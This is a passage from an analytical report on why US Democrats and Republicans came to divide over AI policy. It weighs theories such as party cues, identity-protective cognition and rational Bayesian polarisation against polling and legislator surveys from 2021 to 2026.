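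*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) develops this idea for AI, using a survey of state legislators and four state cases. It names four triggers, each of which can set off a party division or help prevent one. The fourth is an issue's placement in a policy subsystem. A policy subsystem consists of the committees, agencies, lobbyists and experts who regularly deal with a subject such as education or policing, together with their usual ideas about what is wrong and how to fix it.

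| Trigger | Cooperation is more likely with | Division is more likely with |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | a new problem, such as software whose reasoning nobody can inspect | an old dispute that AI makes worse, such as racial inequality |
| Policy tools | research, or a duty to notify people | binding rules and bigger government agencies |
| Stakeholders (the people who take part) | academics whom both parties find credible | civil rights groups on one side and industry on the other |
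| Policy subsystem | a field with little party conflict, such as planning for natural disasters | a field where the parties already have fixed positions, such as criminal justice |

A choice about one trigger affects the others. Congress could, for example, hold hearings on the July break-in at Hugging Face. If members treated it as a weakness in the country's cyber defences, they would call security officials, who would probably recommend tests. If they treated it as corporate negligence, they would call consumer groups and trial lawyers, who would recommend liability, and the hearing would soon resemble many earlier ones about business. Trump's June order took the first approach.

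Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for deliberately choosing the most favourable subject under which to discuss an issue. It resembles venue shopping, in which campaigners look for the institution most likely to favour them, such as a court instead of a legislature. A senator who wanted Republican votes for testing frontier models could present the testing as defence policy, and would lose some of those votes by presenting it as consumer protection.

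Republican legislators tend to listen to business, which usually opposes regulation. But an established industry may ask for rules when AI threatens its trade, as bail insurers did in Idaho. AI developers were poorly organised in the early years and could not always count on their customers to speak for them. Jacobson and colleagues expected this chance for cooperation between the parties to fade as developers became better at lobbying and the threatened industries adapted or disappeared.

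They also warned that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Two parties can vote for the same weak rule for opposite reasons, one hoping to strengthen it later and the other hoping to prevent a stronger one. Their cooperation ends when somebody proposes the stronger rule, even though neither party has changed its mind. The 2024 House task force may have been an example, since its recommendations were not binding.

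If the triggers matter, the same legislators should split along party lines over one AI bill and agree on another in the same year, depending on how the sponsors define the problem and which policy tool they choose. Amending a bill to replace a mandate with a disclosure requirement should win votes from the other party. A similar party gap on every AI bill would count against the theory.

The theory is also hard to refute. It has four triggers, each of which can work in either direction, and most bills contain something that could unite or divide the parties. An analyst who already knows that the parties split on a vote can always find a trigger to explain it. A fairer test would have coders classify the bills without knowing the votes, then predict which ones divided the parties.

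### Identity-protective cognition

People can follow party cues out of simple trust, as a patient follows a doctor's advice. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, described a less innocent process called identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them apart from their own group.

Kahan first used the idea of identity-protective cognition to explain why white men in the United States worry less about many risks than women and minorities do. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that white men who favour hierarchy and individualism dismiss a danger when the warning threatens an activity on which their standing depends. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, which publishes the group's work, a study of 1,800 people supported this by showing that people's cultural outlook changed how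 race and sex related to their fears.

*Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. An ordinary person who is wrong about global warming does no measurable harm to the climate or themselves, because one person's votes and purchases have too little effect. But disagreeing with friends and colleagues may hurt them a great deal if the group treats the opinion as a sign of loyalty. They therefore benefit more from fitting in than from being right, and they come to accept the evidence that suits the group without noticing. Kahan regards this as rational for the individual but harmful when millions of people do it at once, because a democracy then cannot agree on what the danger is.

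Kahan expected careful thinkers to be more divided along party lines than other people, because they are better at finding flaws in unwelcome evidence and quicker to see what a technical claim implies for their side. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* reports that the people who score highest on tests of effortful reasoning are the most divided over climate change and gun control. If bias came from lazy thinking, they should be less divided than others. If Kahan is right, teaching the facts would be a poor remedy. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) recommended preventing facts from becoming badges of identity.

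Identity protection is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, the habit of judging evidence by what one already believes. Kahan (2016) explained how to distinguish them in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*. On a new subject, people have no belief to confirm, so confirmation bias gives no reason to expect them to divide by party. If they are protecting an identity, however, they should divide as soon as they learn enough to see which answer suits their group. On a familiar subject, researchers can test for identity protection by keeping the evidence the same and changing what it implies for the group. Kahan cites an experiment in which supporters of free markets rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technical remedy that would not require limits on industry.

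A similar test for AI would give Republicans the same report on loss of control, with an introduction saying either that private laboratories could solve the problem with better engineering or that only a federal licence could. If readers found the evidence weaker when told that a licence was necessary, they would be judging it by its political consequences. The theory also implies that the party gap should be widest among the best reasoners, whatever their interest in politics.

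The mechanism needs a belief that people already recognise as a sign of group membership. In June 2026 most Republican voters wanted a formal review of advanced models, so a Republican could support one without disagreeing with most of the party's voters, and people had little group identity to protect on that question. Cruz and Carpenter (2024) note a rival explanation in *The Roles of Identity- and Belief-Driven Motivated Reasoning and Source Credibility*: apparent partisan bias in people's reactions to a message may come from an honest difference over which sources are credible.

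### Organised interests

Other theories hold that interest groups and activists start the process. In his first theory, Zaller assumed that experts devise policies and politicians then spread them. By 2012 he had abandoned this view and described parties as coalitions of "policy demanders", groups that care intensely about a particular issue and work together to nominate candidates who will serve them.

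On this view, a group with a strong interest in AI first looks for a party whose other members can accept its demands. It offers money, volunteers or endorsements, which matter most in primaries, when few people vote. Candidates who want the nomination adopt the group's position. Cues matter only in the last step, when the party's other supporters hear the position from leaders they trust and begin to repeat it. The average voter's opinion limits which positions the party can take but does not determine which one it chooses.

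Several groups could turn AI into a partisan issue, among them investors who want light regulation, safety organisations, trade unions and residents who oppose data centres. The parties should divide over AI if the industry aligns with one party and its opponents align with the other. If the industry instead supports friendly candidates in both parties, the dispute would be within each party.

If the theory is right, groups should make their demands before politicians take positions, and two Republicans who depend on different donors should differ about AI even if their voters are alike. Evidence against the theory would be politicians taking positions before the groups were active, or positions that had no connection with support from either side.

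Researchers have trouble checking whether donations change politicians' votes because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Donations and votes could therefore be strongly correlated even if the money changed no votes. It helps to follow the same politician before and after a donation, or to look at what politicians do when a donor changes parties. Zaller admitted that he could not offer strong evidence for his new account as a whole.

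### Real differences over government, markets and risk

The parties might also disagree about AI because their supporters want different things. In that case, the division would be reasonable and wouldn't need to be fixed.

Two people can accept the same facts about an AI law, make no errors, and still have reason to vote differently because they weigh its effects differently. Suppose both agree that a licensing law would cut the chance of an AI disaster from 4% to 2%. The first thinks such a disaster would be 100 times as bad as the burden of the law. For her, the law's expected benefit is twice its burden (0.02 × 100 = 2), so she should support it. The second cares more about economic freedom and thinks the disaster would be 30 times as bad as the burden. For him, the expected benefit is only 0.6 times the burden (0.02 × 30 = 0.6), so he should oppose it.

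Jacobson and colleagues found such a difference in their survey. Legislators of both parties were about equally worried about AI's social and ethical risks, but Democrats preferred more formal regulation. People can also reasonably disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who fears the state may want strong evidence before letting it block a training run, while someone who fears large companies may want the same before trusting them to train without supervision.

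However, values are a poor explanation for disagreement over facts. Kahan pointed out that Americans argue less fiercely about whether progressive taxation is just than about whether humans are warming the planet. People can't learn how the atmosphere works from their preference for low taxes. Similarly, a dislike of regulation can justify opposing a licence for frontier models, but it is not evidence that AI agents cannot spread across the internet.

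If real differences explain most of the division, the parties should be closer on the facts than on the remedies. The division should follow people's general attitude to regulation, so Democrats who favour free markets would side with most Republicans. It should also outlast a change of leader. Trump's attempt to pre-empt state action on AI fits this account poorly, because a principled distrust of Washington would favour leaving AI to the states, as Ron DeSantis wanted.

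Several of these theories imply different reactions if Trump were to endorse compulsory tests for frontier models. If cues matter most, Republican voters would come to support the tests, starting with the most attentive. If organised interests matter most, members of Congress who depend on the tests' opponents would still oppose the policy. Voters with a settled dislike of regulation would also oppose it, for their own reasons. If identity protection is at work, Republicans would not only accept the policy but also start to find the old safety reports convincing. If the triggers matter, Trump's success would depend partly on whether he presented the tests as national defence or as consumer protection.

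### An illustrative example: two readers and one warning

People who distrust different sources can end up further apart after reading the same thing, even if they reason perfectly. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth and Carl each think there is a 30% chance that a certain AI danger is real. Both then read an AI company's public warning about it.

Ruth thinks such a warning would have a 90% chance of appearing if the danger were real and a 30% chance if it were not. Carl thinks a sincere company would stop work, so a public warning looks more like advertising to him. He puts the chances at 60% if the danger is real and 80% if it is not.

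Bayes' theorem gives the correct new estimate. It is the chance that the danger is real and the warning appears, divided by the total chance that the warning appears:

- Ruth: (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 ÷ 0.48 = 56%
- Carl: (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74 = 24%

Ruth and Carl began in agreement and are now 32 points apart. Whether each estimate rose or fell depends only on the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is real divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger is not. A ratio above 1 raises an estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Ruth's ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so her estimate rose. Carl's is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so his fell.

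Now suppose that, instead of the warning, they had read a report from investigators they both trust. Each thinks the report had an 80% chance of reaching its alarming conclusion if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Both would then calculate the same probability that the danger is real: (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 63%.

Evidence from a trusted source can move opponents in the same direction without making them agree. If Ruth and Carl read the report after the warning, Ruth goes from 56% to 84% and Carl from 24% to 56%. Both become more worried, but they are still 28 points apart because the report does nothing to settle their disagreement about the company. These figures assume that the investigators did their own work. A report that relied on the company's account would add less.

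Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this kind of divergence is irrational and when it isn't. Many psychologists had regarded it as a plain error. The paper defines belief polarisation as two people with opposing beliefs both becoming surer after seeing the same data. Ruth and Carl started from the same estimate, so they show the more general pattern of moving in opposite directions.

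Jern and colleagues proved that two people who agree on how likely the data are under each hypothesis must shift their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they start. Their beliefs can shift in opposite directions if a third factor also affects the data and they disagree about that factor. In one of the paper's examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. The spectator who believes Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who believes Jones is playing white concludes that Jones is.

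For Ruth and Carl, the third factor could be the company's character. Suppose both accept that a candid company would issue a warning 96% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Both also accept that a company that uses warnings as advertising would warn 48% of the time if the danger were real, because it would often quietly stop work instead, and 100% of the time if it were not, because warnings take little effort. Ruth thinks there is a 7 in 8 chance that this company is candid, and Carl thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance. Those beliefs produce exactly the percentages Ruth and Carl started with. Carl's 60%, for example, is a quarter of 96% plus three quarters of 48%.

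The same warning will raise Carl's estimate once he puts the chance that the company is candid above about 41%, even if he still trusts it less than Ruth does. Another warning would not raise his trust that far, but seeing the company stop work at its own expense might.

Jern and colleagues simulated this kind of divergence by drawing random probabilities for three suitable arrangements of a hypothesis, some data and a third factor, and the two simulated people diverged in roughly 5 to 12% of trials. They also reinterpreted an older study in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each side became surer of its view. The story could reasonably reassure people who expect breakdowns and care about whether engineers contain them, and alarm people who think a safe plant would not break down.

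To test whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues asked 417 participants to diagnose a patient using two conflicting test results and a chart showing how common four diseases were. In one version, the correct response was to become more certain of the first diagnosis. When the researchers reminded participants that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain, which was wrong. The researchers called the results "qualified support" for their theory.

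A widening gap between parties is even weaker evidence of bias, because it can appear when everyone gives the evidence the same weight. Kahan imagined three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study of global warming and agree that its results are three times as likely if humans are the main cause as if they are not. Beforehand, two of the Democrats and one of the Republicans think humans are probably the main cause. The study raises the third Democrat's estimate of that probability above 50%. It barely moves one Republican, who started at 1%, and the other two Republicans had already read it and taken it into account. The gap in agreement doubles from 33 to 67 percentage points, although nobody has reasoned badly.

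Real partisans may still be reasoning badly. Carl can use Bayes' theorem to calculate with his 60% and 80%, but the theorem doesn't supply those numbers. He may have studied how companies behave, or he may have picked up his distrust from his party because believing the company would embarrass him among his friends. In the second case his arithmetic is still correct, but Kahan would call his reasoning politically motivated.

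Carl's reaction to silence from the company would test his reasoning. If a warning lowers his estimate that the danger is real, the lack of one must raise it. By his own numbers, the chance of silence is 40% if the danger is real and 20% if it is not, so silence should raise his estimate from 30% to 46%. If he would take a warning as hype and silence as a sign that all is well, he is using distrust to protect a conclusion.

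The same rule limits how much of the division this theory can explain. Carl sees a 74% chance of a warning and a 26% chance of silence, and the average of the two resulting estimates, weighted by those chances, is 30%, the same as his original estimate. A standard Bayesian can never expect his estimate to move in a particular direction. The philosopher Kevin Dorst objects that real people can often predict which way their opinions will go. He argues in *Rational Polarization* that such shifts can still be rational, but only if one gives up some of the standard assumptions. If a new Republican in 2024 could have foreseen that he would come to share his party's view of AI, whatever that turned out to be, distrust of the companies would not be enough to explain why he did.

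## What surveys show about voters

Until the 2024 election, Republican voters were somewhat more wary of AI than Democratic voters. By the middle of 2026, Democrats were warier on most poll questions, although majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The switch came at about the time Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Theories of party cues predict something like this, but polls can show when opinion changed much more reliably than they can show why.

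### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, put the figure at 46% for 2023 and 51% for June 2025. Republicans went the other way, from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

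Democratic concern was rising and Republican concern was falling, so what Tech Brew (2025), a technology news site, called "a rare consensus" may simply mean that Pew polled the parties when their levels of concern were briefly similar. Neither trend was visible in the national average, which was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025.

It was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which breaks the result down by age but not by party. The nearest later measure by party comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Asked what AI would do to the country over the next ten years, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative effect. Sampling error alone could produce a five-point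 gap in samples of this size, so general pessimism about AI still hardly divides the parties.

Republicans and Democrats do differ in how much they trust the government to regulate AI, but which party is more distrustful changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked 5,119 adults in February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The gap between the parties was 13 points, compared with 16 in 2024.

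Many people seem to have judged AI regulation according to who was in charge. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States. Democrats had probably not lost faith in regulation itself, since doubts about regulation in general would have applied to the EU too. The survey also helps to date the reversal. Pew worded its question differently that time, but two months after Trump took office, Republicans already trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did.

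The parties moved apart on trust in companies' handling of AI. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the Republican share had fallen to 53% and the Democratic share had risen to 65%.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations, shows a similar split. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, May 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans, by a growing margin. The newspaper overstated the split when it wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, because 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

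Anthropic, which was new to the ranking, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in the year Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Perhaps Republicans' growing liking for AI companies raised their rating of Anthropic while their loyalty to the president lowered it. That would explain why Anthropic stood out, but it is a guess from a single year's rating.

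The most frequent measurements come from Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University. Since 18 April 2024, he has used an automated system to recruit 11 new people every day and ask how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) converted the answers of the 8,551 people surveyed by 31 May 2026 to a scale from -3 to +3 and grouped them by month to compare the parties. From December 2024 onwards, Republicans' average support was higher than Democrats'.

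Average support for AI in the whole sample was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. It rose slowly until about 18 April 2025 (standard error 19 days), then fell by roughly one point a year. The two parties' levels of support crossed about four months before this decline began, so the decline can't have caused the crossing.

Jones recruits through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, so his respondents are not a random sample of the country. He surveys only eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, before dividing them by party, so the true crossing could have come somewhat earlier or later. But Pew draws its panel from random samples of home addresses, and its figures moved in the same direction over the same period.

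Jones suggests three possible reasons for the crossing. Republicans may have liked AI more as it became more commercial, Democrats may have disliked Elon Musk's growing association with it, or people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party holds power. Jones plans to collect data until at least June 2027, and could test the third explanation if power changed hands again before he stopped. If that explanation is right, support for AI should rise in the party that gains power relative to the party that loses it.

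### Why one poll finds consensus and another division

Two polls in 2026 each found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI, but one publisher emphasized the parties' agreement and the other their difference. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little. Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) describes this as "bipartisan demand" for regulation. In a September poll for The Economist, the polling company YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said very serious, and emphasizes how much more Democrats worry.

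Annenberg could describe its results as agreement because both its figures were above 50%. Consensus can mean that a majority in each party holds the same view, or that the gap between the parties is small. Because of this ambiguity, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) can state that AI "is not a polarized issue" and note differences between the parties in the same sentence.

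A single poll can support both the claim that worry about AI crosses party lines and the claim that it divides the parties. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, began their news story about the poll by observing that worries about AI cross party lines, and mentioned the 22-point gap much further down.

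The table below lists the main results by party, ordered by the size of the gap between the parties. The last column is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican percentage.

| Answer | Poll, date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025, 5,023 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI will affect the country negatively | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
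| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026, 1,559 | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
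| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026, 2,140 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026, at least 1,401 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

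Part of the variation comes from which answers the pollster counts. Suppose that 50% of Democrats call a risk very serious and another 35% call it somewhat serious, while the figures for Republicans are 30% and 50%. Counting only "very serious" gives a gap of 20 points. Adding the two answers together gives 85% and 80%, a gap of 5. YouGov reported only the top answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported in its headline that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, combining the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned.

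Pollsters also differ in whom they count as a partisan. Pew and Annenberg include people who call themselves independents but lean towards a party, whereas YouGov reports independents separately. Leaners tend to be less committed than people who identify with a party, so leaving them out will usually widen the gap between the parties. The definition of an independent varies too. In Annenberg's press release, 72% of independents thought the government had done too little, but in its later tables for the same survey the figure is 61%. The tables count people who didn't state a party as independents, which probably explains the difference.

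#### Worry, speed and regulation

The parties are further apart on some of AI's dangers than on others. In June and July 2026, Annenberg asked about six areas of life in the same format, so differences in wording can't explain the results. On the environment, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points on jobs (66% and 50%) and 9 points on both children's safety online (66% and 57%) and privacy (74% and 65%).

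The parties had already spent decades fighting about the environment, so this pattern supports Jacobson and colleagues' idea that AI becomes partisan where it involves an issue the parties already dispute. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports smaller differences in an earlier poll, conducted in 2025 by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment, and 6 points more likely to expect it to harm the economy. The gap over the environment may have widened since then, but the two polls asked different questions.

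Polls about the speed of AI development also don't establish a trend in the partisan gap. In YouGov's 2026 polls for The Economist, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 9 points in early May (77% and 68%; YouGov, 2026), 5 points at the end of that month and 12 points in late July. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap two weeks after Trump had dismissed the warnings from AI companies. Although that is nearly double YouGov's July figure, it doesn't establish that his remarks widened the gap.

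But the last figure comes from a different pollster. Each YouGov poll had about 1,550 to 1,600 respondents and a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If a third of the respondents belonged to each party, the margin on the gap between the parties was about 8 points in either direction, so the polls could have found gaps of 5, 9 and 12 points even if the public's views had not changed. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise to 22, but the change of pollster could account for it. YouGov could settle this by repeating its July question word for word.

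Republicans and Democrats differ more over regulating AI than over how much it worries them. How much people think the government has done depends partly on which administration is in office and partly on how much they want any government to do. Americans also distinguish between whether AI should advance and how fast. Jones found that people, on average, supported further development in the same months that most people told Pew AI was advancing too quickly.

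#### Trust in politicians

The 65-point gap in the last row of the table comes from a question that named two politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. In the same survey, the same Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little.

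The 65-point gap on AI regulation was the smallest of the eight issues, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of people who thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same, at 22% in each party, compared with 6 or 7% for immigration. Matt Levendusky, who has also studied party cues, took part in the survey and concluded that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

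AP-NORC's September results suggest that people had not yet settled on a party to trust with AI. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people in each party preferred their own. Neither party had issue ownership of AI shortly before the midterms. On Trump's handling of AI, 31% approved and 67% disapproved.

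#### The trade-off with China

The answers change again when a question makes people choose between caution and staying ahead in AI. In a poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research organisation, 43% preferred to stay at the technological frontier, while 35% preferred to develop AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead (ITIF, 2024). In December 2025 Fox News gave voters a similar choice, between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development.

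To choose the responsible option, ITIF's respondents had to accept losing the lead. Fox News connected speed with staying ahead but did not tell voters that care would mean falling behind, so they could hope for both. Wording may not explain the whole difference in the results, because the polls were eighteen months apart and one surveyed voters while the other surveyed all adults. The cautious answers still differed by about 45 points, which is more than almost any party gap in the table.

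*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to the Politico Poll in September 2026 saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to slow down if the country might fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. This matches AP-NORC's finding that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and the protection of workers, while Republicans cared more about competing with countries like China and Democrats cared more about the environment.

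A disagreement like this one can be about values or about whether a slowdown would put China in the lead. The pollsters asked respondents to assume that it would ("even if" China leads), but some respondents will not have believed it.

Support for caution is high when a question describes its drawbacks more vaguely. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9% were opposed. Republicans, including leaners, made up about 39% of Annenberg's respondents in the summer. If the same was true of Quinnipiac's, about 64% of Republicans would have supported the requirement even if all of the 14% who did not express support were Republicans. In that extreme case, everyone else would have supported it, leaving a gap of about 36 points between the parties. Overall support of 86% is therefore compatible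 with a large partisan difference.

### Four sets of beliefs about the economy

Single survey questions can miss how people's opinions are related. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and in particular whether it would help workers or replace them. They published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* as "Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI".

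The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that assumes each person belongs to one of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and finds the groups that best reproduce the data. For example, people who expect AI to lower prices may usually also expect it to help workers. The researchers did not sort people by party, age or income beforehand, so if the groups match political loyalties, that result was not built into the method.

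The researchers found four groups of voters, including optimists and people who feel threatened by AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that optimists expect companies to use AI to assist their workers and to offer better and cheaper products. People who feel threatened expect companies to replace workers to save money, and they expect consumers to suffer as well. Optimists favour helping workers to adapt, for instance by retraining them, while people who feel threatened want to delay or prevent job losses, if necessary by banning some uses of AI.

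These beliefs correlate with existing political preferences, and Dolan writes that voters are "already sorting themselves into opposing camps". Respondents were surveyed only once, so the data can show this correlation but not that people are moving into camps. The sample also includes Canadians, who do not vote for either American party.

The groups in the study disagree about whether AI replaces workers or assists them, and economists can investigate this by measuring AI's effect on jobs. If people choose policies because of what they expect AI to do to jobs, good employment data should change some of their policy preferences. But if their politics determine both their expectations and their policy preferences, the data may change neither. A single survey can't distinguish these two explanations because both would produce the same correlation between expectations and policy preferences.

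### Who changed their minds, and why

Most of the trends above come from repeated cross-sections, surveys that put the same question to a new sample each time. They measure the net change in a group's answers but do not show which people changed their minds, or whether anyone did, because the group's membership may have changed instead.

Republican concern could have fallen from 59% to 50% in several ways. Nine in every hundred Republicans could have stopped worrying, or thirty could have stopped while twenty-one others started, which would mean that opinion was far less settled. The figure could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if concerned Republicans left the party. If 18 of the 59 concerned Republicans in every hundred had left, 41 of the remaining 82 would be concerned, which is 50%. Losing nearly a fifth of Republicans in two years would have shown up in other polls,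 so departures cannot be the main explanation. But if only eight of the 59 had left, the figure would still have dropped to about 55%.

To see whether individuals change their views, researchers need a panel, in which they interview the same people more than once. Annenberg interviewed people in February and March 2026, and 1,241 of them answered again in June and July. Their opposition to new data centres in their area rose by an average of 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), so many of them had changed their answer within four months.

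The share of them who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. Some people must have become more pessimistic and others more optimistic, and the changes cancelled out. Some of this movement is probably noise from people without a firm opinion who picked a different answer the second time.

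Annenberg published both sets of results on data centres by party, but not the individual changes. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Strong opposition rose from 37% to 54% among Democrats and from 24% to 36% among Republicans. The researchers had recorded people's party in an earlier survey, so opponents joining the Republican Party cannot explain the increase.

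This doesn't fit well with the theory that voters simply follow their leader, because Republicans moved away from the position of a president who wanted more data centres. People who live near a building site may learn things from it without needing a politician to interpret them. Most voters have no such experience of loss of control, so they may rely more on cues from politicians when they think about it. The data-centre results are therefore a poor guide to how Republicans would respond if Trump changed his position on frontier models.

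Differences between the parties can also reflect other differences between their supporters, such as age. Young people lean Democratic, and in Annenberg's summer survey 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But age has only a small effect on the party gap. If adults under 30 made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, and the share aged 65 and over were ten points higher among Republicans, this would add less than two points to the gap. Experience with AI cannot explain much either, because 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans in the same survey had used it many times or almost every day in the past month.

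The cause of the reversal after 2024 is harder to isolate because Trump's return was only one of many changes. Musk became more closely associated with AI, data centres spread, and the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third to about half between 2024 and 2026. Every survey since then was taken amid all of these changes, so their effects are hard to separate. Respondents may also have answered questions about AI to show approval or disapproval of the president, without changing their view of the technology. Experiments can separate some of these explanations by randomly assigning people to see different messages.

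A longer panel would also help. Suppose researchers had interviewed the same thousand Republicans every few months since early 2024 and asked how closely they followed politics. If they were copying their leaders, the most attentive should have changed their views first, soon after Trump stated his position. If they were reacting to better chatbots, the heaviest users should have changed first, whether or not they followed the news. And if their trust in the government rose in January 2025 while their views of AI companies stayed the same, they were probably reacting to the change of president rather than to anything they had learned about AI.

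## How legislators divided

State legislators of both parties reported similar levels of worry about AI in 2021 and 2022, but Democrats were already much more supportive of formal regulation. By June 2026, party was a good predictor of what a member of Congress said about AI. Republicans still disagreed among themselves about pre-emption, and enough of them had opposed their leaders in 2025 to block it.

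Researchers and reporters have studied state legislators, local officials and members of Congress. The studies took place in different years and used different questions, so their results don't form a single trend.

### Similar worries, different remedies

In December 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators a short survey about AI. Just under 2% of the offices replied, 129 in all. They came from 44 states, but not from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

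The researchers asked respondents which of two statements came closer to their view. One was that AI's benefits are tremendous and its social and ethical risks will not be too difficult to address. The other was that those risks are a major concern and innovators need to take them more seriously. Among Democrats, 76% chose the second statement, compared with 70% of Republicans.

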